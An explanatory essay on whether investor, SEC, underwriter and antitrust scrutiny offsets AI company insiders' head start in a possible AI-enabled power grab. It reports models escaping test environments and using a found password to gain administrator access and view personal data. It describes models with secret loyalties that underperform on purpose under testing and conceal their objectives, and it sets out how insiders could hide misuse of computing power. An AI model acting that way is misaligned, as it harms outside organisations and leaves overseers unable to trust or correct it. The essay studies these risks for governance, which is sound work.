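# Whether public and official scrutiny of large AI companies offsets their insiders' head start in assets

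## The argument that size makes a company easier to watch

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Only a few companies do this, because it takes enormous numbers of chips, the electricity to run them, scarce engineers and a great deal of outside money. Researchers in AI governance have begun to ask whether the people in charge of such a company could use it to seize political power. They worry about insiders, meaning executives or a small circle within the company who could direct its systems and resources to their own ends. Insiders are defined by their position, whatever their intentions.

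Insiders at a large AI company already have computing power, money, staff, customers and contracts. A rogue group, meaning a small group outside any large company that seeks power with AI it has built, bought or stolen, would have to acquire these before it could try anything. This difference is the insiders' asset head start. But a large company is watched by investors, regulators, legislators, reporters and its own employees, while a dozen people with a stolen model may have almost nobody watching them. Whether this scrutiny makes up for the head start is an open question. Nobody appears to have measured the trade-off directly, so any answer has to rest on arguments about AI and on the record of scrutiny in other settings.

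### What insiders have and a rogue group lacks

The main treatment of the danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Two of its figures, collected in April 2025, show the scale of spending on AI. The Stargate project, a private investment in AI infrastructure, planned to build 20 data centres for $500 billion. The paper also cites an estimate that the largest single training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027.

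Insiders also have earlier access, because companies use new models before they sell them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it. This lead can be as short as a few months. By its chief executive's account, Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024, and it released the model in June. Such a lead matters little while progress is slow, but it could matter a great deal if AI systems took over AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after that happened.

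The gap is narrower than the sums of money suggest. According to a footnote in the Forethought paper, the cost of developing a frontier model rises about 2.5-fold a year, but the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold a year. Less wealthy groups can therefore often reproduce a frontier capability one or two years later, and a thief who copied a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) could do so sooner. Such a group would still lack the chips to run very many copies of the model, the staff to improve it, and the customers and government contracts through which a large developer's systems reach other institutions.

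### The argument in five steps

Set out as premises, the case that size works against insiders runs as follows.

1. A power grab with AI needs assets: computing power, money, skilled labour and access to institutions.
2. Insiders at a frontier developer already have them.
3. Assets on that scale attract watchers.
4. Watchers detect an attempt to turn the assets to private ends.
5. Detection leads to intervention.

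Scrutiny here means outside examination of a company by people who have a legal right or a financial reason to look, or who do so habitually in their work. Much of it comes with particular assets. When a company raises money, investors, lenders and underwriters carry out due diligence, the checks they make before they commit funds. A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The disclosure rules are based on whether information is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Staff can become whistleblowers. Customers learn what a product does by using it, and a defence ministry that buys AI will want its own people to test it.

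The argument is strong mainly because an insider cannot easily get rid of these watchers without giving up the asset that brought them. AI could undo this by letting a company replace its engineers, who are potential witnesses, without losing the labour they provide.

Detection occurs when someone other than the insiders learns what is going on. Intervention is later action that stops or reverses the conduct. People who discuss oversight tend to confuse the two, but a newspaper can detect conduct it has no power to stop, and an agency with the power to stop it may never hear of it.

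### Slow and visible, so far

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept much of the argument as it applies today. They write that building a significant military force is currently "inherently slow and visible". It takes many people a long time, and they think others would notice a private army and shut it down well before it could challenge a national military. They present this as common sense, without a count of cases. Their point also concerns soldiers and weapons, which are harder to hide than a change in how a company uses its computers.

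The good behaviour of arms manufacturers, which hold dangerous assets under official scrutiny, supports the claim less than it seems to. In the AXRP podcast's August 2025 interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the host asked whether such a company had ever used its own weapons to stage a coup. Davidson knew of no case, but his explanation did not mention outside scrutiny. He said that weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the military and strongly committed to the rule of law, and that a state buys from several suppliers, who would all have to collude. Both obstacles would shrink if weapons operated themselves and one, two or three companies supplied the AI behind them. The corporate coups he could cite were carried out by rich US companies in poor countries, the "banana republic" cases, and he called them rare.

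Large companies are easier to watch largely because they need many people, so automated labour could weaken this argument. A Forethought paper argues that once AI can do physical as well as mental work, it could design and manufacture weapons with no human involvement, which would make secrecy far easier. The paper applies similar reasoning to AI research, where a few leaders could replace human researchers with AI systems and develop increasingly strong models that nobody else knew about.

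Leaders could also hide what their internal models can do. A model with a secret loyalty, one that appears to serve its institution while working for somebody else, might underperform on purpose when outsiders test it. Auditors might have weaker AI than the company, or too little access to the model's internals and training data to find the problem.

The authors stress that all this presupposes AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025. They thought then that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. They expected it to become easier, but they also expected detection methods to improve, and they did not claim to know whether concealment or detection would improve more.

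In the AXRP interview, Davidson was more specific about what would worry a plotting insider. Employees might run their own checks, and outside users might notice something odd. Records of the training data might survive, as might an old copy of the model, and somebody could try a new test on that copy five years later. Military reviewers, already on guard against foreign spies, might closely inspect anything they bought. Davidson thought it possible that, for most of a period of very rapid AI progress, the honest advice to a plotting executive would be "seems like you might get caught". A head of state faces less of this risk because he can openly demand loyal AI systems and claim a legitimate reason. But a company has exclusive access to its own best models by default, whereas a government would have to intervene heavily to get exclusive access.

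Davidson treated the risk of exposure as a real disadvantage for company insiders in particular, but he imagined that a sufficiently advanced AI system would eventually find a way around it. He was unsure how late that would happen.

Some outside scrutiny may end sooner, for commercial reasons. Stix and colleagues expect developers to release fewer of their most advanced systems, because a company gains more by keeping them for its own research than by selling access to competitors. Customers and independent researchers cannot test a model that is not released, and Stix and colleagues warn that a company could then accumulate power without anyone outside detecting it. In a scenario about a chief executive who takes power, the AI Futures Project assumes that one company has a commanding lead, that its chief executive wants power, that developers can give AI the goals they intend, and that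 others cannot reliably check those goals, so nobody catches the attempt.

### What companies must now disclose about internal models

Part of the case for hidden capabilities rested on a gap in the law. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that developers then had no duty to disclose publicly what their internally deployed models could do, although some had made voluntary commitments. That month, Stix and colleagues described the governance of internal deployment as apparently absent. In more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, they found that the word "deploy" could often be read to cover internal use, but this was only a possible reading, not a working regime.

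California has since filled some of the gap. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as filling a void left by Congress. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model and must report critical safety incidents to the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Other duties apply only to "large" developers, so a small rogue group would probably never be subject to them.

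California requires large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, including risk from their own internal use of models, though they may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. These summaries are confidential, and the Legislature's digest lists them as exempt from the state's Public Records Act. Comparable obligations under the EU's AI Act also require disclosure directly to regulators rather than to the public, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

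The statement of April 2025 is partly out of date, because a state agency now has a right to some information about risks from internal models. It is still close to correct about the public, which has no right under the California law to a full account of what those models can do.

The information the agency receives is also of limited use for this purpose. The company writes a summary of an assessment for which its own leadership is responsible. An honest company's summary could warn the state of a dangerous capability, but a leader with something to hide would help decide what went into it. The reports could also be too infrequent. If the scenario to which Davidson gives a 40% chance came about, three years' worth of progress would fit into little more than one reporting period.

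### When people notice and nothing stops

Governments may find it harder to stop company insiders than to notice what they are doing. The Forethought paper considers it risky and comparatively implausible for a chief executive to go straight to a secret military build-up. It takes more seriously an executive with a near-monopoly on advanced AI who first achieves broad industrial dominance, which he could convert into force if somebody challenged him. That growth would be widely reported. In one of the paper's illustrative scenarios, the government sees the danger and tries to break the company up, but by then the company is strong enough to resist. A real government might be late because antitrust cases and new legislation can each take years, and because blocking a political decision is often easier than getting one made.

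Detection alone can achieve little, as the history of ordinary coups shows. Coup leaders announce themselves, yet they have often won with a tiny part of the armed forces. In 1967, sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, told AXRP that soldiers mainly want to avoid ending up on the losing side, so each does what he expects the others to do. A majority may oppose the coup and still stand aside because none of them knows that the others oppose it too. One can imagine regulators and investors hesitating in a similar way. An agency that has noticed something troubling at a powerful company may wait for another agency to act, and shareholders may wait for the agency.

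Scrutiny can also work without anyone detecting a plot. The Forethought paper suggests that leaders might contemplate seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, so safeguards that keep the opportunity from arising would prevent the attempt. This is plausible but almost impossible to measure, because attempts that never happen leave no record. A count of detected plots would therefore understate what scrutiny achieves.

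### Three positions on the trade-off

No author cited here defends the general claim that scrutiny cancels AI company insiders' head start because any serious misuse of their assets would be exposed and then stopped. The remark about private armies implies this only for armed force and only at present, and the same authors argue that automation could end that situation.

The Forethought paper takes the more modest view that scrutiny reduces the head start without removing it. It recommends that developers share information about their systems' capabilities and their use of computing power, so that others can notice a problem and intervene. It argues that measures like these could substantially reduce the risk, but acknowledges that a powerful leader might dismantle many of them on the way to power. It counts government oversight among the safeguards that no leader could remove alone.

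Scrutiny could also end up protecting insiders through regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favor those it regulates over the public. The Forethought report contains parts of this argument. It mentions that a leading developer could lobby for restrictions on its competitors, perhaps on grounds of national security, and that a chief executive could use economic and political influence to delay action against the company. The report does not conclude that oversight as a whole would serve the people it is supposed to constrain, so the full argument goes further than the report does.

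The three views predict different things about companies that have already been through heavy scrutiny. If scrutiny cancelled the advantages of size, serious misconduct at large, closely watched companies should have come to light quickly and been stopped soon afterwards. Long concealment, or long delays between exposure and action, would fit the view that scrutiny only reduces the head start. Evidence of capture would be rules that large companies helped to write and that are more expensive for their smaller rivals.

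## Securities disclosure and investor due diligence

How much investors and the public can learn about a frontier developer depends mainly on whether it sells its shares to the public.

### From private company to public filer

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to register the shares it sells with the SEC unless an exemption applies. Most start-ups use an exemption for sales to "accredited" investors, meaning institutions and people above certain levels of wealth or income. Within 15 days of the first sale, the company files Form D, a short notice that names its executives and directors and states the amount it wants to raise. The form contains no financial statements and nothing about the technology. The company still may not lie to its buyers, but it does not have to disclose anything else to the public.

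A company can lose this privacy by having too many shareholders. Under section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a company with more than $10 million in assets must register and report regularly once 2,000 people, or 500 people who are not accredited investors, hold a class of its shares. The rule applies regardless of what the company makes. The limit used to be 500 holders of any kind, which helped push Google into listing in 2004. Congress raised it in 2012 and stopped counting employees who receive shares as pay. A fund that pools money from several hundred people usually counts as one holder. A company that limits its number of holders can therefore stay private however valuable it becomes.

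A company that decides to list can first send the SEC a confidential draft of its Form S-1, which it revises privately in response to comments from the agency's staff. It must publish the S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before the road show, in which executives present the shares to large investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic announced its confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and its public filing 147 days later, on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). SpaceX, the rocket company that had acquired Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February, took 49 days, filing confidentially on 1 April and publicly on 20 May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, so outsiders had 24 days with the document before they could buy.

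The SEC's staff check whether a filing is complete and clear, but they do not certify that it is true. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard cover notice that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy or adequacy, and that anyone who claims otherwise commits a crime. The agency can hold up a defective registration, suspend trading for up to ten business days, sue the company, and ask a court to bar an executive from running public companies, but it cannot make a developer switch off a model.

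Once a company has listed, it owes three main kinds of report.

| Report | Main contents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Form 10-K, every year | Audited accounts, description of the business, risks | 60, 75 or 90 days after the year ends |
| Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters | Accounts that an auditor has reviewed but not audited | 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends |
| Form 8-K, after certain events | Major contracts, a director's departure, a change of auditor, a material cyberattack | Usually four business days |

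The shortest deadlines for annual reports apply to large companies that have been reporting for at least a year. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company as a non-accelerated filer, the class with the longest deadlines. Anthropic, one of the most valuable companies in the world, will therefore have 90 days to publish its first annual report.

The SEC wants to make quarterly reporting optional but had not done so as of late November 2026. On 5 May the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies file a half-yearly report, Form 10-S, in place of 10-Qs. According to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026), the new form would be due 40 or 45 days after the half-year ends and would get the same auditor review as a 10-Q, which is lighter than a full audit. On 23 November the law firm A&O Shearman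 still described this as a proposal in *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), and expected final versions of some of the agency's rules in early 2027. Few people would have to agree to the change, because a single commissioner can now vote on rules and enforcement, according to Corso's *SEC Changes Quorum Requirements As Peirce Exits* (2026).

Regular reports are already slow, and the proposal for half-yearly reporting would make them slower. An event on the first day of a quarter can stay out of them for about 135 days, and half-yearly reporting could extend that to about 225 days. Another proposal would give every newly listed company lighter duties for at least five years. By A&O Shearman's description, that would apparently include a company worth a trillion dollars.

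Form 8-K is faster, but the SEC wrote its list of reportable events for ordinary companies. A developer has to report a big contract or the loss of a director within days. No item on the list covers a powerful new model that the developer has trained and kept for itself.

### What counts as material

Much of what goes into these reports depends on materiality. The reasonable-investor test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) and is easy enough to apply to past events. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) concerned a merger that might never have happened. Basic, a maker of materials for the steel industry, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks while it was talking to another company. Shareholders who sold in the meantime missed the higher price that the buyer later paid, and they sued. The Court ruled that the materiality of an uncertain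 event depends on weighing its probability against the size of its potential effect on the company.

Take a company worth $1.5 trillion, which was the low end of the range that press reports gave for Anthropic before it listed, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Suppose its executives privately see a 1% chance that a scandal over the misuse of its models will halve that value. The expected loss is:

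0.01 × (0.5 × $1.5 trillion) = $7.5 billion

Most listed companies are worth less than that, but it is only 0.5% of this company's value, and its share price might move by more on an uneventful day. The Court gave no figure above which a risk becomes material, so lawyers could argue either side.

Suppose the same event also does $5 trillion of damage to people who own no shares and cannot recover the money from the company. The expected loss to investors is still $7.5 billion. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so a 1% chance of human extinction counts in this calculation as a 1% chance of losing $1.5 trillion. That is an expected loss of $15 billion, the same as for a 1% chance of an ordinary bankruptcy.

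Chakravorti (2026) objected to the filing on much the same grounds in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. Those 69,800 words, about 30% of the document, cover catastrophe, lost jobs, rogue agents and concentrated power, but as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harms to everyone else. He points out that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law already requires to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. He has some stake in the idea because he runs a register of AI harms that could supply the contents. His examples of harm are a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud and a Polish doctor who lost skills by relying on AI. Readers of a statement built around such cases might still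 not know who controls the company's most capable models.

Good news for shareholders can also be material, as the merger was in *Basic*, so a secret plan to seize power could well meet the definition if it would make the company dominant.

But a company does not have to publish a fact merely because it is material. The Court noted in *Basic* that silence is not misleading unless there is a duty to speak. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), it held that an omission breaks the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes the company's other statements misleading. Otherwise, the company has to disclose the fact only if a form requires it. An executive with a secret plan could often comply with the anti-fraud rule by never raising the subject. The company's own officers and lawyers also make the estimate of probability, and the executive would hardly give the lawyers the information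 they needed for it.

### Three developers under three levels of disclosure

The public learned about xAI's finances because SpaceX listed its shares. The listing raised $86 billion in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Axios reported that SpaceX lost $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, and $4.27 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Those totals combine xAI with rockets, satellite internet and the social network X, so they are a poor guide to what xAI does.

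SpaceX told buyers before they paid that they would be unable to outvote Musk, though this disclosure did not reduce his power. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, and Musk holds enough of them to decide any matter that shareholders vote on. SpaceX also said that it would be a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and intended to use the resulting exemptions from some governance requirements.

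Anthropic's arrangement is more complicated. Kahawatungu reports in *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* that the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single Class F share, held by a company they jointly own, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The trust's five members have no financial interest in the company, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the trust to take over only once enough founders have left, and he thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds from the filing's 33 exhibits that chief executive Dario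 Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

This may be the most useful part of the filing for anyone worried about insiders, because it identifies who belongs to that small group. It shows, for example, that the founders would need the employees' support to override the trust, which nobody could have worked out from product announcements.

OpenAI has published nothing comparable. It filed a confidential draft before its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it would not list in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Hindustan Times reports that the listing has moved to next year. The SEC's staff have therefore had a draft that the public has no right to read. The public's right to see OpenAI's accounts depends on when the company chooses to sell shares, even though any dangers its models pose do not.

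### What the filings brought out

SpaceX, a competitor, disclosed the price of one of Anthropic's contracts in a filing five months before Anthropic published its own filing. According to a clause that a reader copied into cachecow's forum thread *SpaceX S-1*, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing power in its Colossus data centres, with a lower fee at first. The total is roughly $44 billion.

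An insider may control his own company's filings but not its suppliers', so a large deal with a listed supplier is hard to hide. But the supplier only has to disclose what is material to itself. SpaceX's revenue in the first quarter was $4.69 billion, so it could not leave out a customer paying $3.75 billion a quarter. The same contract would have been far less material to Amazon or Microsoft.

Anthropic's filing gives the best public measurement so far of one developer's asset head start. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Kahawatungu's total for the named computing contracts is roughly $637 billion, while Tom's Hardware and Mowshowitz put the commitments at about $800 billion. On any of these figures, a rogue group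 could not buy its way to the same position.

The filing also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training a new base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft of the weights, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated report. Four of its models had escaped their test environments and reached live outside systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One of them found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, and looked at somebody's personal data. Anthropic had already announced breaches of three organisations in July and a fourth incident in September, so NDTV's description of these failures as previously undisclosed seems too strong, and the filing probably added detail to known events. The disclosure of the delay shows securities law working well. Investors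 had to be told because a late model could mean late revenue, and the public learned of it at the same time.

### What they left out

Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the half-year's computing bill went on training, research and Anthropic's internal use of its own models. Anthropic describes its computing power as a single resource that all its work shares, and it does not disclose how it decides the split, which is the decision an insider would want to control. A small group of insiders could spend 1 per cent of the $5.93 billion, about $59 million, on a private project in six months without altering any figure that an investor would be likely to notice.

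The passages on internal models that reporters quoted from Anthropic's S-1 are warnings about what might go wrong. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) includes several of them. Anthropic says that its model, Claude, writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also says that models have become better at concealing their objectives, and it expects that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. Another warning is that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries. These are serious admissions for a company selling shares, but readers cannot learn from them what the unreleased models can do today or who may give them orders.

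Anthropic's IPO filing lists insiders among its risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes them as people who take a job under a false identity to get at secrets, or employees pressured into sharing data. Neither description covers a chief executive, who would have signed the filing, using the company's systems for his own ends.

Two older rules come closer to his case. A listed company must report transactions above $120,000 in which a director, executive or large shareholder has an interest. It must also report executives' personal benefits, such as private trips on the company jet. An executive who used the data centre for a private political project would arguably be receiving such a benefit. But somebody in the finance department would have to know that the project was private, and they couldn't tell that from how busy the computers were. The SEC proposed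 a drastic rewrite of its executive pay rules in November 2026, according to A&O Shearman.

Critics disagreed about the tone of Anthropic's filing. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety, which he called a governance issue. Mowshowitz had nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment as a mundane problem and tries to sound like a normal company. The length of the warnings doesn't show which critic is right, since companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, according to Jay Ritter, who studies listings at the University of Florida and also spoke to CBS News. A long list also protects the company, because investors who lose money on a risk it disclosed have a weaker case if they sue.

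### What private investors can check

Before a company lists, investors see only the information they have negotiated for. The National Venture Capital Association publishes a model agreement that many US start-ups adapt. It gives larger investors yearly and quarterly accounts, a budget, and a right to visit the company and inspect its books, but it lets the company withhold trade secrets and deny competitors access. An AI developer's weights and training methods are trade secrets, so the right to inspect tends not to cover questions about hidden capabilities. Investors competing for a place in a popular funding round also lack the bargaining power to demand more.

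The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022 shows how little professional due diligence can find. Investors had valued FTX at $32 billion that January. Temasek, the Singaporean state investor, lost $275 million. It said afterwards that it had spent about eight months on due diligence and had reviewed audited accounts that showed a profit. The SEC's complaint against the founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, alleged that FTX had been diverting customers' money to his trading firm, Alameda Research, from the start. FTX's software exempted Alameda from the automatic controls that applied to other customers and let its account balance fall far below zero.

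Investors naturally ask for accounts, but the crucial evidence at FTX was in its code. A secret loyalty in an AI model would also be in software, and it would be harder to find, because nobody can yet read a model's weights the way a programmer can read an exemption in a trading system. FTX also held a stake of roughly 8% in Anthropic, which its estate sold in 2024, according to Augment.

Theranos, a blood-testing company, raised more than $700 million from private investors. According to the SEC's 2018 complaint, it told them it would have over $100 million of revenue in 2014, when it had little more than $100,000. Many of them accepted that the technology was a trade secret and did not insist on testing it. Walgreens, a pharmacy chain that invested in Theranos and wanted to offer its tests in stores, hired a laboratory expert. John Carreyrou recounts in *Bad Blood* (2018) that Theranos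 kept the expert out of its laboratory. He urged Walgreens to be careful, but it went ahead, partly because it feared that a rival chain would get the deal.

Both companies were private and never had to produce a registration statement, so they are evidence about private due diligence, not the SEC's process. They are also famous because the checks failed, and nobody knows how many frauds due diligence has prevented, since an investor who finds something wrong usually just declines to invest. How much fraud remains undetected is a separate problem. Still, in both cases sophisticated investors with money at stake failed to uncover a lie about the main product or the main asset. Misuse of a small fraction of a developer's computing power would be harder to detect than such a lie.

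### Underwriters and the right to see records

A public offering brings in reviewers who face greater losses if they miss an error. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who buy shares can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the registration statement. They can sue the company, its directors, everyone who signed the statement, and the underwriters, which are the banks that sell the shares. The company has almost no defence. An underwriter is not liable if it can show that it made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe that the statement was true when it took effect.

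In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a case about a builder of bowling alleys, a federal court held that underwriters had to verify what the company's managers told them. After the telecoms company WorldCom went bankrupt over accounting fraud, a judge ruled in 2004 that its underwriters could not rely on audited accounts if they had ignored warning signs. The underwriting banks paid about $6 billion in settlements.

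Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led a syndicate of 22 banks for Anthropic, Kahawatungu reports, and the same two banks are listed first on the cover of SpaceX's prospectus. Their lawyers would have questioned executives and read contracts and board minutes. This is probably the most thorough outside examination a developer undergoes. But it happens once, before the listing, and the banks get their fee only if the sale goes through. Their liability also concerns the truth of one document. If no form requires the company to explain who can direct its internal models, the banks have little reason to find out.

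After the listing, shareholders can ask to see records. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law has long let them inspect a company's books for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, and courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court ordered Palantir, a data-analysis company, to do so because the company had conducted important business by email and had no adequate formal record.

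In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. Shareholders can now generally get only a fixed list of documents, including the charter, minutes of board meetings, materials directors received, and three years of annual accounts. They must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity. If the company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce something equivalent. To get anything else, a shareholder must show a compelling need and provide clear and convincing evidence that the particular record is essential.

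An insider plot would leave traces in chat messages, access logs and training records, but probably not in board minutes. Shareholders would therefore need strong evidence of the plot before they could see the records that might prove it. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware and SpaceX in Texas. Texas also passed a law in 2025 that keeps shareholders from seeing most emails and text messages.

Federal rules are moving the same way. According to A&O Shearman, the SEC proposed in September 2026 to abolish the rule that lets shareholders include proposals in a company's proxy materials, and warned in October that investors who coordinate pressure on a company may lose their simpler reporting status. These changes make little practical difference at SpaceX, where Musk can outvote all other shareholders.

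### Investors who are also suppliers

Anthropic's largest outside backers do a great deal of business with it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* quotes the filing's description of the three cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Sales through Google, Amazon and Microsoft made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Amazon has invested about $18 billion, holds a stake of roughly 9%, and may invest up to $15 billion more. Anthropic has multi-year commitments to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the computing power. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, points out that some of the companies receiving such payments are also Anthropic's shareholders and lenders.

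Unlike a pension fund, a supplier can see how many chips a developer is using and when demand jumps. Anthropic acknowledges that the cloud companies also have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". In an emergency, a supplier might be able to cut off the developer's access to chips, which would stop a misuse of AI far more directly than a lawsuit.

Google may not want to, because it would be risking $114.5 billion of guaranteed payments and the value of its own shares. Its funding may also have the opposite effect, because Google can tie $30 billion of it to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Walgreens was in a similar position on a smaller scale. It had better access to Theranos than most investors and a commercial reason to discount its own expert's warning.

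Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so no single supplier need see all of its computing use, and each could easily assume that an unexplained jump was ordinary research. Rijo reports that Amazon has also agreed to cap its stake at 12%, which limits its influence as a shareholder. The cloud companies' rivalry with Anthropic might make them more watchful, but it also gives Anthropic a respectable reason to keep its research secret from them.

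SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic, while its own subsidiary competes with Anthropic's models. SpaceX published the price Anthropic pays because of its duty to its own investors, though it also had no commercial reason to protect Anthropic's privacy.

### The national-security exemption

Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act is sometimes taken for a general permission to hide secret government work from investors. It is narrower than that. The preceding paragraph, 13(b)(2), requires companies to keep accurate books in reasonable detail and to maintain internal accounting controls. Section 13(b)(3) lifts those two duties, and the liability for breaching them, under these conditions:

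- the matter concerns the national security of the United States;
- the person is acting in cooperation with the head of a federal department or agency responsible for such matters;
- that official has issued a specific written directive, under presidential authority, which sets out the facts and circumstances it covers.

A directive expires after one year unless the official renews it in writing. The official must keep a file of all directives and send a summary to the intelligence committees of the House and the Senate every October. In 2006 President George W. Bush gave the Director of National Intelligence the power to authorise such directives. The statute does not require anyone to publish the directives, so outsiders cannot tell how often officials use the exemption.

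A directive under section 13(b)(3) does not excuse a company from filing annual or quarterly reports, and it does not permit fraud. Separate SEC rules forbid companies to include classified information in their filings, and the Attorney General can delay the report of a cyberattack if publishing it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. A developer could therefore omit a classified project from its filings without a directive. A directive would also let the company keep the project out of its own books, where an auditor might otherwise find it.

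Company insiders acting alone could not lawfully use the exemption. They would need a senior official's cooperation, and a developer's relations with the government can be poor. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The exemption matters more if insiders and officials are working together, because the official who signs the directive is then part of the scheme. The only outsiders with a right to hear of the directive are the two committees, which could wait up to a year for a summary.

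## Antitrust review

Unlike investors and the SEC, antitrust agencies can delay one company's purchase of another, and can ask a court to block the purchase or to break up a company that has become too dominant. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) share this work.

### How merger review works

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires the parties to a large deal to notify both agencies before completing it. The steps below follow the FTC's account, and the 2026 thresholds come from Illinois Lawyer Now's *New Federal Premerger Filing Thresholds Set* (2026).

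1. The parties work out whether the deal is large enough. They need not file if it is worth $133.9 million or less. Above $535.5 million they must file whatever their own size, unless an exemption applies. In between, they file only if one side has roughly $267.8 million in sales or assets and the other has $26.8 million.
2. Buyer and seller both send in forms with data about their businesses and their industry. The agencies then agree which of them will review the deal.
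3. The parties wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer. If the agency does nothing, they may complete the deal.
4. An agency that wants to know more issues a "second request" for internal documents and data, and it may question staff under oath. The parties cannot complete the deal until they have substantially complied and then waited, typically, another 30 days.
5. The agency drops the matter, negotiates conditions or sues to stop the deal. The FTC used to combine a lawsuit with a trial before its own administrative judge, but it now challenges mergers only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*.

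Companies reported about 2,000 deals to US antitrust agencies in the year to September 2025, and the agencies issued second requests in 41 of them, or 2.1%, according to Mondaq's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity And Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*. The agencies took enforcement action in 18 deals. The parties abandoned four of those before any lawsuit and restructured another four to meet the DOJ's concerns.

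The public sees very little of this. The law makes the filings confidential, and the FTC's *Reporter Resources*, a guide for journalists, lists only one thing the agency publishes during the process: a notice that it ended a waiting period early.

The agencies also learn less from a filing than they did in 2025. An expanded form that took effect on 10 February that year required more internal documents and written accounts of where the two businesses overlapped. A federal judge in Texas struck it down about a year later. According to Mondaq's *The HSR Rollercoaster*, he objected that the FTC could not name one illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have prevented. That test is hard to meet because no one can list the illegal mergers that the agencies overlooked.

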